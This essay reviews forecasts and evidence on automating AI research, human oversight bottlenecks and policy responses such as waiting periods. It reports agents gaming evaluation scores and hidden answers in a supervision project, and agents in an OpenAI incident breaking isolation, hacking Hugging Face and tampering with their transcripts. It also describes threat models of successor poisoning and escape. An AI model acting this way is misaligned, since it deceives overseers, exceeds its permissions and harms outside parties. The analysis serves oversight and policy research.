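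In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the forecasters were right to revise their forecasts but should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described what was happening inside their companies. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

People can also reach different forecasts from the same evidence. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, at the end of November. Erdil put the chance of a software explosion within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two differ mainly over whether better AI could keep making progress through many tenfold improvements with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly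 fixed supply of real-world data. They still agreed that a 20 per cent chance is high enough for governments and companies to need a plan.

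## When people stop doing, choosing and checking AI research

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is about a system that a company would rather have than its best human researchers. People could become unnecessary for some parts of AI research before such a system exists, and could keep working on other parts long afterwards. A role no longer needs people if a company could remove them without making its research slower, more expensive or less reliable.

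### Doing the work

People are no longer needed for a research task once AI does it equally well at the same cost or less, including the cost of failed attempts and of the time people spend identifying them. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and someone has to check every attempt an agent makes at it. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts at delegated tasks of about that length. At that rate, if a check takes half an hour, each success uses about 1.1 hours of human time (0.5 ÷ 0.46). If a check takes an hour and a half, each success uses 3.3 hours, which is longer than the researcher would take alone.

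AI does best where checking takes almost no effort. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results don't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

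*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the supervision project that Anthropic published in April 2026, allows a rough comparison of what human and AI researchers cost. The task was to find ways to train a larger language model on a small model's unreliable judgements of which of two chatbot answers was better. A method scores 0 if the larger model does no better than the small one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct judgements. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, and the same $18,000 would have paid them about $160 an hour.

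The comparison slightly favors the agents, because the people were adapting old methods while the agents could invent new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also explains that the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective score. Still, for this kind of problem, the condition for doing without people is nearly met, if not already met.

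People may go on doing tasks that AI can do because of slow adoption, regulation or a shortage of chips. A company short of chips may want to keep its researchers even if AI is better at everything. Suppose the chips that run one agent can produce either ten programs or two careful reviews in a day, while a researcher can produce one program or one review. Each review takes the place of five programs if the agent does it, but only one if the researcher does. The company therefore gets the most done if the agent writes programs and the researcher reviews them. Economists explain this division of work by comparative advantage.

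Comparative advantage gives the researcher a job but doesn't make the researcher indispensable. In this example, the agent can do two reviews a day, so a day of the researcher's work is worth at most half a day of the agent's chips. If running agents became cheap enough, the company would save money by letting the researcher go.

Human work may become more valuable before people stop doing AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect this because AI makes each person more productive, while the tasks that only people can do limit how fast the rest can proceed. A company could therefore automate nearly all of its research and still be hiring researchers at higher salaries.

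### Choosing what to pursue

People are no longer needed to choose research directions when AI's choices would produce as much progress as people's choices would, given the same time and chips. AI could reach that point by judging ideas as well as people do, or by testing so many ideas that judgement matters less.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could learn which ideas are likely to work, as researchers do from experience. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked the model which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on pairs in which at least one idea was newer than its training data.

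| Test | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas, several fields | 1,585 | 77% | about 50% for untrained models |
| Published ideas, language research | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for experts voting in groups of five |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | – |

The system also beat the best expert on each topic, who averaged 60 per cent. It showed little sign of relying on shortcuts, such as favouring the newer idea or one from a famous laboratory.

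The large test is strong evidence that a model can learn to predict results. The comparison with experts is much weaker evidence, because it covered only 45 pairs, of which the system got 29 right and the experts 22, and the experts spent an average of only nine minutes on each. They might do better with ideas they had worked on for months. The test on unpublished ideas matters most for new research, but random guessing on its 33 pairs would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time.

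Even modest accuracy would be useful when chips are scarce. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas. If a company could test only one idea from each pair, a system that was right 63.6 per cent of the time would find 27 per cent more of the better ideas than tossing a coin. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to make these predictions match or beat leading general-purpose models. But that work didn't establish how much the predictions help researchers shortlist ideas.

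In both projects, someone had already thought of the ideas and decided which benchmarks counted. Research also involves many smaller decisions, and Anthropic tested Claude on those, using its staff's work from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, for instance while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggested step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April.

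These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because they cover only cases in which the researcher's choice could have been better. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would win more than half of all decisions only if over two-thirds of the researchers' choices could have been better. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so the result also depends on another Claude's estimate of what would have happened. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, since both models were tested on the same cases.

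A system can also take a project from idea to finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing work, runs experiments, and writes and reviews a paper. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33, above the usual acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team hadn't withdrawn it as planned.

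The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The system's common failures included naive ideas and code that implemented ideas incorrectly.

People also selected the most promising outputs at every stage. According to Wen and colleagues, the team started with 256 candidate papers. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with many others, at greater total cost. That is true, but a company would still have to find the three worth reading among the 256. The team looked for papers that fitted the workshop's theme, had working code that matched the idea, and were correctly formatted. Much of this selection was checking, so the experiment suggests that AI can't take over choosing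 until it can also recognise bad work.

AI systems could instead make up for poor judgement by running more trials. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in twenty of an AI system's, the AI system needs four times as many trials for each success. The extra trials hardly matter in the supervision project, where each training run took less than two hours, but they matter a great deal if each one takes a large share of a company's chips for weeks. More trials can therefore replace judgement only where small experiments are a good guide to large models. How far fixed compute would limit an intelligence explosion depends on the same condition.

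Volume also helps only if the agents try different things. In the supervision project, people gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight the training gave to different examples. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. They still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, but well below 0.97. A few words from a person therefore raised the score substantially, though a program that assigned varied directions might have the same effect.

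People are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's methods can give AI this judgement, and thinks people will probably still set research directions and judge the results in the next stage. It argues that research would keep accelerating even if AI never acquired good judgement, because breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer are years apart and most progress comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument for a speed-up, but it doesn't show that AI could do without human judgement, since a company that kept making small improvements to the wrong method could waste years of computing.

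### Checking the results

People no longer need to check a result if an automatic test or an AI reviewer can judge at least as well as they can whether it does what they want. Mathematics comes closest to this, because a program called a proof checker can verify every step of an argument written in a formal language such as Lean.

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, solving one of the Millennium Prize problems. People had chosen the target. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved and set a new internal model to work on the rest. Quanta Magazine reports that the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 autonomous agents.

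The agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. The search produced about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read that much. Nobody had to read it to verify the proof, because a false proof wouldn't have passed Lean's checker.

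Anthropic used the same kind of check for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had already proved it on paper and expected a computer-checked version to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents finished one in 11 days. A person gave them only occasional high-level instructions, such as which part to do next. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as the main public library of Lean mathematics. Anthropic reports that the proof relies on three standard axioms and that two independent programs have checked it.

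People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force, which the official prize problem allows. The proof checker would also have accepted a proof about a less interesting equation. But a theorem's statement and definitions are far shorter than its proof, so people have little left to check.

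Most AI research has nothing like a proof checker. Researchers looking for a better way to supervise AI have to score each method, and an agent can raise the score without finding a better method. The agents in the supervision project did this in several ways. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although the task was to learn from the teacher's judgements. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest.

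Agents even worked out some of the hidden answers. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so an agent could change its answer to one question, resubmit and see whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat but hadn't predicted any of these tricks. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

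Anthropic caught the cheating and disqualified those entries, so cheating doesn't explain the score of 0.97. But a method that doesn't cheat can still fit one test too closely. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on programming. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its full-scale training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic made only one attempt, with a simple way of scoring answers, so other methods might still work at full scale.

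People therefore have much more work left to do when agents are judged by a score than by a proof checker. With the score, people had to invent new tests, inspect the agents' methods and try the results on a real model. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations. They could understand and verify the agents' solutions much faster than they could have thought of them. They expect this advantage to disappear if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents would then get no reward for using methods that people can follow.

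### How people can stay and stop mattering

A person can remain officially responsible for checking work and still have no effect on it. The simplest cause is volume. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined how people reviewed code in more than 2,000 public software projects, including those of prominent AI developers. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the second quarter of 2026:

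| | Change since early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Code submitted by a typical regular contributor | up 183% |
| Share of changes without detected AI use that another person reviewed | steady at about 80% |
| Reviewers' comments per line, no AI use detected | down 54% |
| Reviewers' comments per line, AI use detected | down 64% |

About as many changes had a human reviewer as before, but comments per line of code fell by more than half. Because contributors submitted almost three times as much code, the total number of comments per contributor still rose slightly. This suggests that reviewers had about as much attention to give as before and spread it over far more code. Accounts that submitted changes in bulk received even less review. People reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024 and 30 to 40 per cent, or even fewer, in 2026.

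Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Reviewers may have less to say about tidier or simpler code, and some may now take problems to an AI agent before commenting in public. These are also open projects, so review inside AI companies could be better or worse.

Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors, and weren't significantly faster on average. Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Experienced researchers won't forget everything they know in a few months, but their successors may never learn it.

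When people can't keep up, the obvious solution is to have AI check AI, and this can work well. Anthropic estimates that its automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused past failures of its Claude website. Chan and colleagues add that AI agents leave detailed records of their work and that other AI systems can watch them continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff.

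A second AI reviewer is much less useful if it has the same blind spots as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20 per cent get past both. Two copies of one model probably share more blind spots than two people with different training.

Reviewers with similar overall accuracy can also make different kinds of mistake. The AI Scientist's automatic reviewer predicted which papers a conference would accept with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, the same as human reviewers. But it approved 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas people approved only 17 per cent of rejected papers in a comparable experiment at another conference. People were no more accurate overall because they turned down many more good papers. For a company that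 wants to keep mistakes out of its next model, approving bad work is more dangerous than rejecting good work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test directly whether people still understand the research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and results without help from AI. The team wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts often can't. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes AI development conditional on such a test. The audits would reveal reviewers who approve work they don't understand, though a company in a close race would have a strong reason to make the questions easy.

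### Signs an outsider could look for

Few of these changes are visible from outside a company. Chan and colleagues list 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research and how well people oversee it. Several of them correspond to the roles people play:

| Role | Sign that people matter less | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | Spending moves from salaries to compute, and more compute goes to running agents | Outsiders can make rough estimates |
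| Choosing | Managers adopt AI's recommendations on training runs and chip allocation with few changes | The company, through staff surveys |
| Checking | Work that people have reviewed has as many faults as work they haven't | The company, if it records faults and reviews |

Each sign can mislead. Spending on compute also rises when a company trains larger models. Managers may adopt AI's recommendations because they agree with them after careful thought. Reviewed work may have more faults because people review the riskiest changes, so a company would learn more by picking changes for human review at random.

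Chan and colleagues suggest an experiment that would give a clearer answer, in which people alone, AI alone, and people and AI together do the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, people would no longer be adding anything to those tasks. The result would apply only to the tasks tested, and short, well-defined tasks would make people look less necessary than they are.

Staff numbers are the easiest sign for outsiders to follow, because job adverts and professional networking sites give a rough count. But they may be the last to change. If human work becomes more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around it, a company could keep hiring until AI can do the final tasks that need people, then cut its research staff very quickly. The other signs would probably appear earlier, but most of the data are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies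 report some of these data confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals.

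## Whether people keep the power to approve or stop each step

People can keep the power to approve or stop AI research even if AI does everything else. They can lose this power by giving it up, by neglecting it or by losing control of the AI. A company may decide to let each AI system start building the next without asking anyone. Managers may keep signing approvals they don't understand, as can happen when reviewers get more code than they can read. Or managers may refuse approval, and an AI system may continue anyway.

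### What two weeks of human decisions cost

Suppose one cycle of AI research takes 12 weeks of machine work, such as training and experiments, and two weeks of human decisions. Removing the human decisions would shorten the cycle from 14 weeks to 12, so a company loses little time by keeping them.

If the machine work becomes ten times as fast, it takes 1.2 weeks and the whole cycle takes 3.2 weeks. Human decisions take up 63 per cent of that time, so removing them would make the cycle a further 2.7 times as fast.

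| Speed of machine work | Length of cycle | Share taken by people | Gain from dropping human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 14 weeks | 14% | 1.2× |
| 10 times as fast | 3.2 weeks | 63% | 2.7× |
| 100 times as fast | 2.1 weeks | 94% | 18× |

A cycle that includes two weeks of human decisions can never run more than seven times as fast as it did at the start, however fast the machines get. If every cycle brings the same amount of progress, that is too slow to fit five years of progress into six months, which takes a tenfold speedup. Human review can therefore limit an intelligence explosion, but the incentive to drop it grows as the machines speed up.

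A company could give in to this pressure without abolishing review. Cutting the time for decisions from two weeks to two working days would halve the 3.2-week cycle. The company could also begin the next round of work while people are still deciding, which would save time if they approved. But if they refused, the new system would already have been at work for days.

Competition adds to the pressure. A company that keeps the two weeks of decisions might be five cycles ahead of a rival that has dropped them, a lead of 16 weeks at its own pace. If both have the faster machines and gain equally from each cycle, the rival catches up in less than ten weeks.

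### The catastrophic risks

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could greatly increase the risks from advanced AI. Their group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*), so the warning comes partly from people tied to companies that might cause such an explosion.

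Threats could develop faster than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. A model that can help design a virus might also arrive before its developers have good safeguards against misuse. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI, but organisations may be slow to install the defences.

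People could also lose control of the AI systems doing the research. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could "poison" the development of its successors, for example by writing training data that gives the next model the same goals. People who no longer took part in the research could easily miss this. The system might also escape its test environment and keep running on computers its developers don't control.

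AI agents have already broken out of a test environment. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the company gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their work.

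The tampering matters for human approval because anyone deciding whether to let a system continue has to rely on records of what it did. The agents weren't training a successor, so the incident isn't evidence that AI would poison the next model. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which outside evaluators would consider a model's actions problematic, though most aren't known to have caused harm in the real world.

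An intelligence explosion could also weaken the checks that stop any person or government from becoming too powerful. Those checks work because nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state might turn a small lead in AI into a decisive military one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Leaders who had automated the work of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. This danger could arise even if the AI systems did exactly what they were told.

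The danger of losing control depends less on the speed of progress than the other two dangers do. A company that let its AI systems train their successors unsupervised could end up with a misaligned model even if progress were no faster than it is today.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the outcome might be less severe. AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. Competing countries and companies might get similar AI soon enough to keep each other in check, and in some fields better AI may help defenders more than attackers.

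They add that AI could speed up safety research too. How much this helps depends on whether people can tell good safety research from bad, and the agents in Anthropic's supervision project cheated in ways nobody had predicted. If companies relied on such research to justify a faster pace, a mistake in it could make them less cautious even though the danger remained.

### The case that people will stay in control

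In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people will keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects people and institutions will shape, as they did with earlier inventions. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

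In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They reject a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They present this as a worldview and their best guess at the median outcome, without attaching probabilities.

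There is good evidence that adoption can lag far behind invention. The technology publisher O'Reilly cites figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users used the company's reasoning models each day, even though the models were already available. Narayanan told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would follow the same pattern.

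The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can rely on controlling AI without first giving it the right goals. The two sides disagree about speed partly because they are describing different places. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would give most of society more time, but it wouldn't slow the feedback loop much, because that runs inside a few companies that start using their own models almost at once.

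In a September 2026 post, Narayanan discusses Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does and notes that the share at the highest level of automation was still zero. He expects that even if AI took over every task people can specify, people would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. As a precedent, he says many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship only moderately faster.

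He thinks this human bottleneck is good. In his view, people don't have to take part in every task, as long as they can intervene at enough points and companies invest in helping them understand the work. But he warns that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement with no people in the process) could end this balance, and he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

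This is a significant concession from a leading sceptic, because it means institutions may have to act deliberately to keep the bottleneck. It also puts Narayanan close to OpenAI. He quotes the company as saying of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". The remaining disagreement is over how urgently rules are needed and how drastic they should be. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extreme measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

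### Reports, auditors and speed limits

Governments can't protect human decisions they don't know about. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their most advanced models internally first, and that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. They propose that companies regularly report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, who decides to give an AI system a wider role, and what goes wrong.

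Reporting is the proposal most likely to survive competition, since it delays nobody. The main obstacle is that companies want to keep their work secret from rivals. Confidential reports to a government would reduce that problem, though any report helps only if somebody acts on it.

Auditors based inside the companies could respond faster. Chan and colleagues compare them to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants, and to the federal agency that supervises American banks. Independent evaluators could also test a model before the company uses it internally. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and a White House accord encourages the rest of the industry to do the same, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

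An auditor that relies on a company's voluntary cooperation could lose its access if it criticises the company, as METR has acknowledged. A law could give every auditor the same access to every company, so no company would gain by keeping its auditors out. Even then, auditors might see a company making a dangerous decision and have no power to stop it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block a model's training, its use inside the company or its release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects bitter arguments over individual cases, because scientists can't yet assess the risk reliably. Chan and colleagues warn that, under a badly written law, a government could abuse this power by holding back every company except a favoured one.

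They also suggest limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. That would require an agreed scale of capability, which doesn't exist. Amodei's version mostly avoids this problem by setting a waiting period. A company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Regulators would still have to decide which models were "significantly" better, and a company might try to stay under the threshold by making many small improvements.

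A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations. At 60 days, a company could put at most six new generations to work on research in a year, and at 90 days only four. The waiting period also removes much of the reward for dropping human review, because staff can spend two weeks of the 60 days deciding whether to proceed, and skipping that decision would save no time. This works only if the rule also applies to the company's rivals.

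### What companies have done so far

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's research. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. Acting on expectations is the more cautious choice, since an acceleration may be well under way before anyone can measure it.

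But Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides when it has crossed it, and can change what happens then. Its August risk report also described a smaller speed-up than METR thought the evidence supported. A company under commercial pressure could easily interpret unclear evidence in its own favor, so such a threshold is much more reliable if an outsider with access to the data also judges whether the company has crossed it.

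On 30 November Anthropic announced several measures to slow down. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

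As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such measures would buy:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
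| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay, by contrast, would put off dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because research continues in the meantime and Anthropic can use what it learns when the training run starts. A wait delays the research use of every new model, so its effect adds up.

All these figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. That estimate leaves out the effect of moving senior researchers from improving models to making them safe, which might slow Anthropic more than the delay itself. Anthropic also reported using the extra weeks to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

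Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether the company might have just finished a round of training and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by looking at how the company used its chips.

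Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, ranks human control first. Such a code is meant to keep an AI system from ignoring a human refusal. It can't prevent managers from approving everything, and a company in a close race might tell its models to stop for permission less often. Models also may not follow the code. OpenAI's agents, for example, built a message board even though they were supposed to work in isolation.

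### Competition between companies and between states

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap to investors and the race with other companies. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that adopted the longer wait alone could fall behind. Anthropic is free to shorten even the 14-day wait if a rival pulls ahead.

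A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used made-up odds to explain why Anthropic asks everyone to slow down but won't stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would make a bad outcome more likely. But every company can believe it is the careful one, so they might all keep going even if slowing down together would give better odds than 80 per cent.

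Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. The recruiting effect is probably strongest for practices that are easy to adopt, such as admitting evaluators. It seems less likely to persuade a company to accept months of delay.

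A US law could put every American company under the same rule, but not Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do most white-collar work by up to five months. The United States would therefore probably stay ahead even with the longer wait, though the delay might use up most of a six-month lead.

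Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes people can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI. American rules and restrictions on chip exports might give researchers enough time if they need only a year or two, but only an agreement between states could give them a decade.

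The US and Chinese governments have taken only small steps so far. Amodei welcomes a White House plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help the two governments communicate in a crisis but wouldn't commit either to slow down. Chan and colleagues want agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind, and tools to verify that the others are complying. The same chips can serve customers or run AI systems that do research, so inspectors would need to know what a data centre was computing as well as how many chips it had. Chan and colleagues urge governments to develop verification tools and ways to pause particular research workloads in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.
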